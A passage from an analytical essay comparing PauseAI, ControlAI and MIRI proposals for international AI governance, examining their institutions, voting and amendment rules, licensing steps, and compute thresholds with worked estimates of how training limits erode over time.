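Article VI has a more serious flaw, because it would let the agency judge its own research and release itself from the ban. The agency would police the ban, do research on highly powerful AI, and adjust both thresholds. It could also lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Scientists who have spent ten years on a problem are not the best judges of whether they have solved it. The draft also leaves unclear whether the agency could overrule the yearly conference, which reviews the same thresholds, and it gives neither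 body a voting rule.

*A Narrow Path* partly corrects this by giving monitoring to the Commission and research to GUARD, so the people enforcing the limits no longer run a project that depends on relaxing them. ControlAI also scaled back the research goal. The agency in the 2023 draft might one day have built superintelligence, whereas GUARD is meant to develop controllable AI that stays below that level.

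### A company applies for a licence

Suppose an American company applies for a licence to train a model with three times the computation at which a licence becomes mandatory. The domestic steps below follow ControlAI's 2025 version for the United States, and the international steps follow Miotti's account of Phase 1.

The company first applies to the national regulator for a training licence, describing the model's intended use, its plan for managing the risks and its shutdown procedure. It must also satisfy the regulator that the model would not break any of the outright prohibitions. The hardest part is probably showing that the model's dangerous capabilities have known limits, because developers cannot yet predict in detail what a larger model will be able to do. Miotti suggests that a developer could prove that a model has no knowledge of chemistry by keeping all chemistry out of its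 training data. This would be very difficult for a general-purpose model that learns from most of the internet.

If the company rents its chips, A Narrow Path would require the data centre to have a compute licence. The operator would have to know who the customer is and prevent unlicensed training, which would give the regulator a second chance to catch a developer that never applied for a licence. Licensed training would then begin under supervision, and the AI Safety Board could order a shutdown if something went wrong.

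The American regulator decides on the application without a vote by the Commission. The Commission periodically checks that the United States has a working licensing system and applies the common conditions, and other countries monitor this too. In PauseAI's scheme, the international agency would decide on the application itself. ControlAI's arrangement should be easier for governments to accept, since no foreign official can refuse an American company a licence. But a lenient regulator could approve a dangerous run, and the Commission might find out only afterwards.

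Miotti also proposes testing the finished model by comparing it with human remote workers on the same tasks. A model that did better than the workers would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computation its training took. The test would therefore cover a company that had found a much more efficient training method. If our company's model passes, firms that want to build products on it apply for application licences.

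If the regulator refuses the training licence because the model would go beyond what any private company may build, research at that level could continue only in GUARD. The company might lend its scientists, but GUARD would share the results with the signatory countries, and Miotti mentions no compensation for the company. If China believed that the United States had wrongly granted a licence, it could complain to the Commission or threaten sanctions. A tribunal would be useful here, because without one the two governments most likely to have such a dispute would have to settle it themselves.

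### Who would control the laboratory?

GUARD would hold the most capable AI in the world, and competing with it would be illegal. ControlAI fears that whoever develops the most powerful AI will be able to dominate everyone else. Miotti acknowledges that the technology concentrates power by default, since anyone who can automate large amounts of labour gains enormous economic and military strength. Miotti's answer is that GUARD would belong to many countries and commit to sharing the benefits, so no single country could take control of the technology.

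However, a government could receive new medicines from GUARD every year and still have no say in what GUARD builds next. Even the benefits are uncertain. The host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast asked why Nigeria should expect to receive discoveries that might also help someone make weapons. Miotti replied that GUARD would release only what it had proved safe, and might share some results only with the governments of participating countries. Restricting results in this way is a sensible precaution against terrorism, but it would also give governments, including some dictatorships, powerful tools that nobody else could use.

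Miotti has a better reply to people who see the whole system as authoritarian. He points out that people aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons at home, and few regard that as tyranny. If dangerous AI spread everywhere, he argues, governments could prevent disaster only by watching everyone, so controlling a few large data centres early would protect privacy better than controlling every home later. This is a good argument for limiting who has the technology, but it doesn't settle who should govern those who have it.

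Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the gains from an international project depend on it having a monopoly, in law or in practice, and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. GUARD meets the first condition fairly well. To meet the second, a treaty would need rules on who appoints GUARD's director, whether any one country could supply a majority of its staff, and who could copy its models. If the laboratory were in the United States and ran on American chips, a future president could seize it regardless of its charter.

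A joint laboratory also does nothing to reduce the danger of the research itself. An AI that nobody can control is as dangerous in a data centre owned by forty governments as in one owned by a company. ControlAI argues that GUARD would stay below superintelligence, but Miotti admits that scientists cannot yet tell where superintelligence begins. The science needed to find that threshold is planned for Phase 2, while GUARD starts work in Phase 1. MAGIC's rule of starting with existing capabilities and advancing only after proof would reduce the risk, but it would also slow GUARD down and make it less attractive to governments that hope for quick rewards.

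*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for dropping the laboratory altogether. Politicians might well agree to fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but this would do little for safety. Replacing the companies with a laboratory would help much more but is probably unrealistic. The essay recommends an international treaty with red lines now, followed by an inspectorate like the IAEA. ControlAI's plan is close to this, with prohibitions in Phase 0 and the Commission in Phase 1, so it could remove GUARD and keep most of its structure, though it would lose the main positive incentive to join.

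The way GUARD is funded could bring back some of the pressures it is supposed to remove. Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* proposed that GUARD sell shares and charge for access to its models, partly to win over the industry. Investors would expect growth, giving GUARD the same reason as today's companies to release products early. Funding GUARD through contributions from member states would avoid this, but the largest contributors would expect influence in return.

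### A court needs willing states

An international tribunal could usefully decide whether a regulator had misapplied the common rules, and it would give a smaller country somewhere to take a complaint against a larger one. But international courts can generally hear a case against a state only if that state has agreed to their jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea.

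A treaty can require its members to accept its court, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does, but a powerful member can still disable the court from within. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear a case. A treaty's court would also need the power to suspend an AI training run before hearing the full case, because trade disputes take years and a training run may take a few months. States are likely to resist that power more than any other part of the court's jurisdiction.

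Miotti's 2023 draft treaty has no court. Under Article XII, the parties to a dispute can go to arbitration or a judge if both agree, and otherwise must keep negotiating. This makes states more likely to sign, but it lets the accused state delay while the disputed model finishes training.

### From a laboratory to a ban

ControlAI's public demands have become simpler since 2024. Its 2025 response to the White House was mostly about the national regulator, with only a paragraph on international arrangements. In that paragraph, ControlAI suggested that President Trump negotiate a deal in which other countries, including China, would accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and pay their share of the costs. The proposal was clearly written for the White House, but it is easier to imagine China joining a common commission than a system of American standards.

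ControlAI's campaign for national laws keeps the proposal for a regulator. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* presents *A Narrow Path* as its groundwork and asks for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, and licensing. It would also require companies to prove, before running a model, that it will not use those capabilities. ControlAI's *Country Agnostic DIP Brief* adapts the American proposal for other countries by suggesting that their AI safety institutes become independent regulators.

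In 2026, Miotti and ControlAI have called for an international ban on superintelligence. Miotti argued for one in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026). *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), written for general readers and published in June, argues for a ban on the ground that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. In Canada, ControlAI has asked the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, with support from members of several parties.

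These headline demands do not include GUARD, the proposed laboratory, and a prohibition does not need it. The Canadian request still implies a body much like the Commission, because someone would have to carry out the verification. ControlAI has not formally abandoned GUARD. The change may be one of emphasis, since lawmakers can endorse a ban without first agreeing on who would own the most powerful AI in the world.

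## Who would decide under MIRI's draft agreement?

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would decide almost everything. At first they would be the only members of an Executive Council that sets policy for every state in the agreement, and either could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, it could tighten the limits on AI immediately, but only for 30 days. PauseAI and ControlAI leave most of these questions open. MIRI settles them in two of its draft's fifteen articles. Article III creates the institutions, and Article XIV governs changes to the text.

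### Two governments and a technical body

States that join the agreement form what MIRI calls the coalition. Its Executive Council sets overall policy, adopts the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The Council makes all decisions by consensus, and if its members cannot agree, the existing rule stands. Any single member can also veto a CTB decision.

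The CTB would start with seven divisions. One would track chips and monitor the factories that make them, and another would check what the chips are used for. Others would control research, test new models, and handle administration and legal work. The Information Consolidation division would collect reports from governments and whistleblowers. MIRI does not propose giving the CTB its own spies, which it says would be unprecedented, so the division would depend on what national intelligence services chose to share. The United States and China would also run their own checks on each other.

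The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. The appointment needs consensus, so either the United States or China could block it and leave the post empty, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's appeals body. Article III does not provide for an acting head during a vacancy. Dismissal also needs consensus, so either country could keep in office a Director-General whom the other no longer trusted.

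Only Council members pay for the CTB, on a scale they agree between themselves. This spares other states the cost but makes the CTB dependent on two governments. If one of them stopped paying during a dispute, the CTB could lose half its income or more.

The two governments would also decide on individual training runs. Training would be unrestricted below 10²² FLOP and banned above 10²⁴. Runs in between would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse or demand changes. A Brazilian company training a model of this size in São Paulo would therefore need approval from officials of two foreign governments, unless the CTB had exempted that kind of work, as it could for medical technology or self-driving cars.

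Other members of the coalition can raise complaints and request inspections, and their representatives help staff the division that controls research. The Council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote there. MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese, and leaves its later membership to negotiation. Adding a third country would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment, so both countries would have to agree. They might well hesitate, because each new member would have a veto, although it would also contribute money.

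### What changed after the book

MIRI's first design was much more conventional than the one that replaced it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) modelled on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues released the replacement on 18 November 2025.

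| | Treaty text of September 2025 | Agreement since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two-year terms | The United States and China at first |
| Other parties | A yearly conference, with one vote each, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects the ten | An invitation to some debates and to a review conference every three years |
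| Council decisions | Majority; two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | ISIA can refuse; 30 days' silence means approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Funding | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members only |
| Amendments | Every party must accept | Council members must agree |

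In a brief explanation of the change, MIRI's team says it wanted to move away from a highly centralised authority. It wanted an international body to help states coordinate, while the leading members did most of the verification with their existing intelligence services. The team calls the switch from "treaty" to "agreement" mostly rhetorical, and international law treats the two words alike.

The notes to the September text already contained the main arguments for the change. Governments might refuse to give an agency so much authority, or doubt that it could stay independent of its most powerful members. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore mention an alternative that starts with the United States and China and adds other countries later. MIRI kept the larger body to illustrate a world in which leaders everywhere had recognised the danger.

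By November, MIRI was planning for a less united world. *The Coalition* (2025) imagines that either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to pause. Other states and companies range from supportive to hostile. MIRI compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. It prefers this to the usual comparison with nuclear non-proliferation because non-proliferation tries to keep an existing weapon from spreading, while the agreement must stop the superpowers themselves from building something new.

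The comparison explains why two rivals might cooperate, but it gives less reason to expect their cooperation to last. MIRI lists seven alliances, from the Greek league against Persia to the campaign against ISIS. By MIRI's dates, the longest was between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. It lasted ten years, and the two sides then resumed their civil war. The halt may need to last for decades. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and superintelligence would remain a threat for as long as somebody could build it. But while wartime allies could see the enemy's army, the danger would stay invisible if the halt worked, and a new president or party leader might conclude that it had never existed.

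The new version takes away smaller states' votes and also gives their developers less confidentiality. ISIA would have kept information about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation. The CTB would share such information with the United States and China so they could make their own checks. Developers would have to submit their training code and let CTB staff examine their data. A French or Indian company could therefore reveal its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors. Article IV requires good security at the CTB but sets no clear limit on what the two governments may receive.

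Parts of the commentary do not reflect the new design. The notes to Article III still compare the Council to the IAEA's 35-member governing board. A sentence carried over from September describes mid-sized training runs as needing a report but no approval, although the article itself now requires two approvals.

### Day 31

The rewriting left one of the Director-General's powers almost unchanged. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts for 30 days and needs the Council's approval to continue.

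Suppose researchers publish a method that trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. The agreement's limits are now effectively ten times too high. On day 1, the Director-General lowers the threshold for the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and the threshold for supervision from 10²² to 10²¹. Developers must stop any training runs above the new ban threshold.

The draft is unclear on whether a Council member could veto the change during the first 30 days. The general veto covers all CTB decisions, but under the emergency clause such changes remain in effect for the full period. Reading the emergency clause as an exception to the veto makes more sense, because an emergency power would be of little use if either government could cancel the change within an hour.

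On day 31, China wants to keep the lower limits and the United States objects, perhaps because American companies have several mid-sized projects waiting. The lower limits lapse, as they would even without an objection if the Council failed to agree. The old limits return, although the new method is still public.

China can maintain the stricter ban at the upper limit in practice, because its inspectors must approve every run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, including those on American soil, and can refuse each one. The United States could do the same to Chinese developers. Neither country can do this at the lower limit, where runs between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP are again unsupervised. With the new method, those runs can produce models that would previously have needed ten times the computation and the signatures of two inspectors.

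The Director-General might reissue the same change for another 30 days, which Article III does not expressly forbid. Doing so every month would make the American veto meaningless, so the United States would probably demand the Director-General's dismissal, which China could block.

Under the September text, the 15 Council members would have sought consensus for 24 hours and then voted. If all 15 voted, eight votes would have been enough to keep the lower limits. The United States could have lost the vote and then had to choose between obeying and leaving. The two-member Council avoids that confrontation because the objector gets its way.

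MIRI defends the consensus rule as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and it would serve that purpose well. But MIRI also expects some progress in training methods despite its ban on the research, so the limits will sometimes have to fall, and either government could use the same rule to keep them too high. It would help to keep requiring both members' approval for a looser limit but let a stricter one stay in force unless both rejected it. WTO trade panel rulings similarly stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. This change would give the Director-General considerably more power, so governments might ask for a longer notice period or an expert review in return.

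Thirty days is also too short for some of the changes the clause covers. When the agreement begins, states get 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared facilities. If the Director-General lowered the permitted size of an undeclared cluster, the order could expire before states had finished moving their chips.

### Amendments without consent

Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement for all parties. The Council must send them any proposed amendment and explain its reasons. Parties can also suggest amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council members agree on it. If a hundred states had joined, the 98 outside the Council could be bound by new obligations that their parliaments had never seen.

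Article XIV departs from the normal rules for amending treaties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers how states make and change treaties, all parties have the right to take part in negotiating an amendment, and an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it. These rules apply only where a treaty does not set its own. Article XIV would therefore be lawful, because a state that joined would be consenting in advance to the Council's later decisions. But a government would have difficulty persuading its parliament to ratify a text that two foreign powers could change.

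The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has much stricter amendment rules and has never been amended. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quote its requirement of a majority of all parties, but that majority must also include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board at the time. Even then, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

Some treaties bind states to changes they voted against. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, can amend the UN Charter for everyone. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals already listed if two-thirds vote in favor, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. These rules are workable because a dissenting state knows that most other states supported the change, which Article XIV of MIRI's draft does not guarantee.

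MIRI's September text went to the opposite extreme. A third of the parties had to support an amendment before anyone formally considered it, and then every party had to accept it, so any one country, even one with no AI chips, could have blocked a change. If the Council recommended the amendment, silence for 90 days counted as acceptance, a shortcut that the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves for technical matters.

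The need for speed does not justify the present amendment rule. The CTB can already change thresholds, cluster sizes and most technical definitions without an amendment. Amendments concern the agreement's purposes and governance, which will rarely need to change within a month. MIRI could keep the American and Chinese vetoes and also require the support of two-thirds of the parties, with little delay to urgent changes.

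### Would other states accept two rulers?

The best argument for the two-member Council is that it matches the distribution of power. A vote of 15 states could not compel either the United States or China. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 190. As a precedent, MIRI cites the arms agreements in which Washington and Moscow verified each other's compliance directly. But those agreements limited only the arsenals of the states that ran them, while a two-member Council would also govern states outside it.

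The Council would not even fully reflect who holds power over AI. MIRI notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The plan also needs South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in those chips. The Netherlands and South Korea would have no vote, and Taiwan would take part only through a special arrangement. An amendment could require the Dutch government to restrict ASML, one of Europe's most valuable companies, without that government's consent.

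States would join largely because staying out would be worse. Only parties to the treaty could own large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues call access to this infrastructure the natural incentive, and mention sanctions and visa bans as stronger ones. The terms are fairly good for a country with no AI industry. It would keep the AI it already uses, pay nothing towards the CTB and get some protection from other people's experiments. Britain, France, India and Japan would give up much more because they have their own AI developers.

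India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it gave five states a privileged position. MIRI's draft is fairer in one important way, because its ban on large training runs would apply equally to American, Chinese and all other developers, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states keep their weapons. But the United States and China would keep for themselves the power to change the rules and to judge whether others had followed them. The consensus rule would also seem to let each of them block an inspection or a penalty aimed at itself.

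Legitimacy has practical value because the CTB depends on governments to tell it about secret projects. A state that joined only to avoid sanctions might do the minimum and keep its suspicions to itself. A few elected seats on the Council, with votes but no vetoes, would give such states a reason to help. The United States and China would not lose control as long as they kept their vetoes.

### The three lead institutions

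| | PauseAI | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institution | AI Safety Agency | International AI Safety Commission | Executive Council, with the CTB under it |
| Who sits on it | Not specified | Unconfirmed | The United States and China at first |
| Who approves a training run | The agency | National regulators, which the Commission checks | American and Chinese inspectors together, for mid-sized runs |
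| How it votes | A "sufficiently large" coalition can block deployment; no other rule | Unconfirmed | Consensus, with a veto for each member |

A smaller country with its own AI companies would probably find MIRI's plan the hardest of the three to accept, because inspectors from two other countries would decide on those companies' training runs. But only MIRI's plan is detailed enough for a foreign ministry to work out in advance who could outvote it, and most ministries would dislike the answer.

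## Where do the plans set limits on computing power, and what do the numbers mean?

MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. PauseAI and ControlAI set their main thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI's plan would in effect ban training above that threshold, while ControlAI's would require a licence.

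The table lists the limits in the three plans and in the treaty that Miotti drafted in 2023. PauseAI's figures date from October 2024. ControlAI's appear in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its brief for governments that might adopt its licensing scheme.

| Plan | Limit | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 1 billion weights (given as an example) | The agency must approve the training run |
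| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP, 1 trillion weights, or expected ability beyond GPT-4 | No training of general systems without a guarantee of safety |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer needs a training licence |
| ControlAI | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | The data centre needs a compute licence |
| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| MIRI | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Ban |
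| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| MIRI | 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| MIRI | Chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer | No sale outside the coalition without authorisation |
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10²¹ FLOP | National regulation |
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on development, possession and use |

Suppose a company wants to train a model like gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft would forbid training the new model. ControlAI would not require a training licence, although its bans on particular capabilities would still apply. PauseAI would probably require a guarantee that the model was safe, because models of this kind outperform GPT-4 despite using less computation. The 2023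 draft would forbid even keeping a copy of such a model.

Governments have set higher thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers above the EU's threshold must assess and manage the risks of their models, but they may still train them. A halt treaty has to stop training before a model becomes dangerous, so its limit needs a safety margin.

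PauseAI's count of weights is the least useful of these measures. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, so the lower limit would cover models no longer considered advanced. A modern model may also use only a small part of its weights for each word. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses roughly 32 billion at a time, which keeps its training compute well below 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues report that *A Narrow Path* prefers training compute to a count of weights because regulators can monitor compute more easily.

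Even a limit in FLOP depends on what counts as an operation. Developers increasingly train with shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to 8-bit numbers. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the shorter formats that most developers use, so a developer could argue that hardly any of its training counted.

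### Why 10²⁴?

In 2023 *Taking control* justified its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as roughly the size of ChatGPT. It pointed out that GPT-4 already scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, that some developers expected human-level AI within a few years, and that most AI work needed far less computation than the limit. It also cited a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. That forecast is weak support for a training limit, because processing power is a rate per second and 10²⁴ FLOP is a total for a training run. Together, these arguments support a limit somewhere near the best models of 2023, but they don't show that danger begins at 10²⁴ FLOP.

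MIRI reached the same number two years later by different reasoning. Because no one knows how much computing power is dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous, Scher and colleagues chose a limit slightly below the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3. That model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was close to the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models at the limit to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted some room for those methods to improve. Arms treaties have also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

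The threshold for supervision is set at 10²² FLOP because models trained at that scale had so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist would not reach it by accident. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is mainly for models that already exist. Many of them took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download some of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from improving them substantially.

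MIRI calls all these numbers best guesses that need more study. The case for a low limit depends heavily on MIRI's view of the risk. A government that shares its concern has good reason to err on the low side, but one that sees superintelligence as a distant possibility would give up useful models for little gain.

### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI chose the cluster limit and the training limits together because a limit on training is of little use if people can exceed it on chips that inspectors don't monitor.

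An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, a format called FP8. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume the chips run at half their top speed. Each chip then performs about 10¹⁵ FP8 operations a second, so sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Each tenfold increase in FLOP takes ten times as long.

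| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 H100s | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months | 3.2 years |

The owner of the largest undeclared cluster would thus need two years to reach the amount of training computation that MIRI's draft bans. Similarly, ControlAI's plan requires a compute licence from about 100 H100s, counted at their 16-bit speed, and a data centre of that size would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the point at which a developer needs a training licence. The lower threshold in Miotti's 2023 draft, 10²¹ FLOP, would be much harder to police because a single H100 can reach it in twelve days.

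MIRI also chose sixteen H100s because very few individuals own that many and because smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to find. To stop people from passing off a large cluster as several small ones, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work on the same task. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would count as one cluster of 24.

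The cluster limit does much less to protect the post-training ban. Sixteen H100s reach the banned level of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so somebody could download a powerful model and give it that much further training on a cluster that nobody has to declare. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval, so the owner would be breaking the rules after the first week, but no inspector would be there to notice. The resulting model could also be more capable than any trained from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, took nearly forty times that much computation.

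Memory limits the size of model that sixteen H100s can post-train. Ordinary post-training needs roughly 16 bytes per weight, so the chips' combined 1,280 gigabytes are enough for a model of about 80 billion weights, a fifth of the size of the largest Llama 3.1. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need less memory, so they work on much larger models.

The times in the table are also optimistic. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That works out to less than a third of the speed MIRI assumes, and at that speed the 73 days would become eight months. But newer chips can run faster by using 4-bit numbers. MIRI's measure of cluster size doesn't count this extra speed, so a newer cluster of the same official size could halve the times if 4-bit training worked well enough.

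Scher and colleagues say the limit on undeclared clusters may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. A cluster that size could still reach the banned level of post-training in five months. Making that take two years would require a limit of fewer than two H100s, and inspectors would have little chance of finding clusters that small. Lowering the post-training limit would not help either, because the difficulty is detecting the run.

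The draft also has no rule for adding up the computing power used in successive training runs on the same model. A developer could do many runs just under 10²² FLOP, each starting from the result of the last, and claim that none of them needed approval. Negotiators could easily fix this by counting all the training a model receives after the agreement takes effect.

### Old models stay, new ones shrink

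MIRI's limits apply to new training. People could keep using models that already existed when the agreement took effect, however much computation was used to train them, as long as any large clusters running them were monitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People who use chatbots at work would notice no change on the first day of the treaty, but the chatbots would improve little afterwards.

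Miotti's 2023 draft is much stricter, because it also bans possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under it, OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. Governments would now have to erase every private copy of the larger open models, which they could not do.

Leaving existing models in use makes more political sense, but it is safe only if those models cannot help to build superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much. That view is harder to defend in late 2026, when developers use their best models for most of their programming and a growing share of their research. The later an agreement begins, the more capable the models it leaves in place, and the more closely inspectors would have to monitor their use.

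DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models in ability, but other companies were using far more computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's limit. Developers seldom publish such figures, so estimates for newer models are uncertain. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Epoch data showing that the computation behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would be around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 4,000 times the limit. This projection will be too high if companies have put more of their chips into inference.

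New models under the treaty would therefore be far smaller than today's largest, but they would be more capable than older models of the same size because training methods have improved.

### How a fixed limit wears away

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for limiting computing power, measured in FLOP. But while a kiloton always represents the same explosive force, the same number of FLOP produces more capable AI every year as researchers find better algorithms and data.

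MIRI assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. DeepSeek-V3 used three times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so after about one year of progress a developer could match it without breaking the ban. On MIRI's assumption, that became possible around August 2026. After five years at the same rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, because 3⁵ is 243.

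The rate is uncertain. MIRI takes it from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range was five to fourteen months, which makes a very large difference over several years.

| Yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after five years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of Grok 4's training |
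|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 10 years |
| 3-fold (MIRI's assumption) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Under 6 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 4 × 10²⁷ | Under 4 years |

A treaty could keep the same limit for several years if progress is at the slow end of the range, but at the fast end, a halt meant to last for decades would lose most of its effect within four years unless somebody lowered the limit or stopped the progress.

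Small projects may gain less than the average suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2025 that much of the measured improvement depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, helped large models far more than small ones, and small models had improved much more slowly than previous estimates implied. If this is right, a hidden cluster of sixteen chips would not become three times as dangerous every year. But Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out much of what developers have since gained from post-training, and the rate for practical abilities could be higher.

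Averages also obscure sudden jumps in progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could make the limits obsolete before any committee had met.

The time between reviews of a limit therefore matters. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year, but in a year the limit could become three times too high. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. At the same rate of progress, a limit would then be only about 20% too high by the next review. The Director-General in MIRI's draft could change the limit at any time, though only for 30 days without the Council's agreement. The CTB would learn of better methods partly by testing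 the mid-sized models it supervises, but it would miss a method that a developer tried only in small runs or kept secret.

Regular cuts would eventually become impractical. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain for five years, the CTB would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below today's threshold for supervision. The permitted cluster would shrink from sixteen H100s to about a fifteenth of one, less computing power than a home computer with a powerful gaming graphics card. MIRI's main reason for also restricting research on algorithms is that it does not want inspectors in people's homes.

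The EU may need to raise its threshold over time, whereas a halt treaty would need to lower its own. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and only a handful had passed it when the AI Act became law. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that hundreds will do so within a few years.

### Is computation a good measure of danger?

The case for using computation rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve fairly regularly as developers train them with more computation and data. Critics reply that this past pattern may not continue. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule fails because its proxy no longer tracks what matters, and discusses compute thresholds as an example. The law firm Cravath (2026) likewise warns that more efficient designs may make FLOP-based definitions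 unsustainable.

The most serious difficulty for a halt treaty is that developers can make a model more capable without much additional training. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, gives better answers when it spends longer reasoning, and that computation counts as inference, not training. Better prompts and software tools can also improve a model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inference may be weakening the link between training compute and capability. They think their limits would probably still work if governments adopted them soon, but might not if governments delayed.

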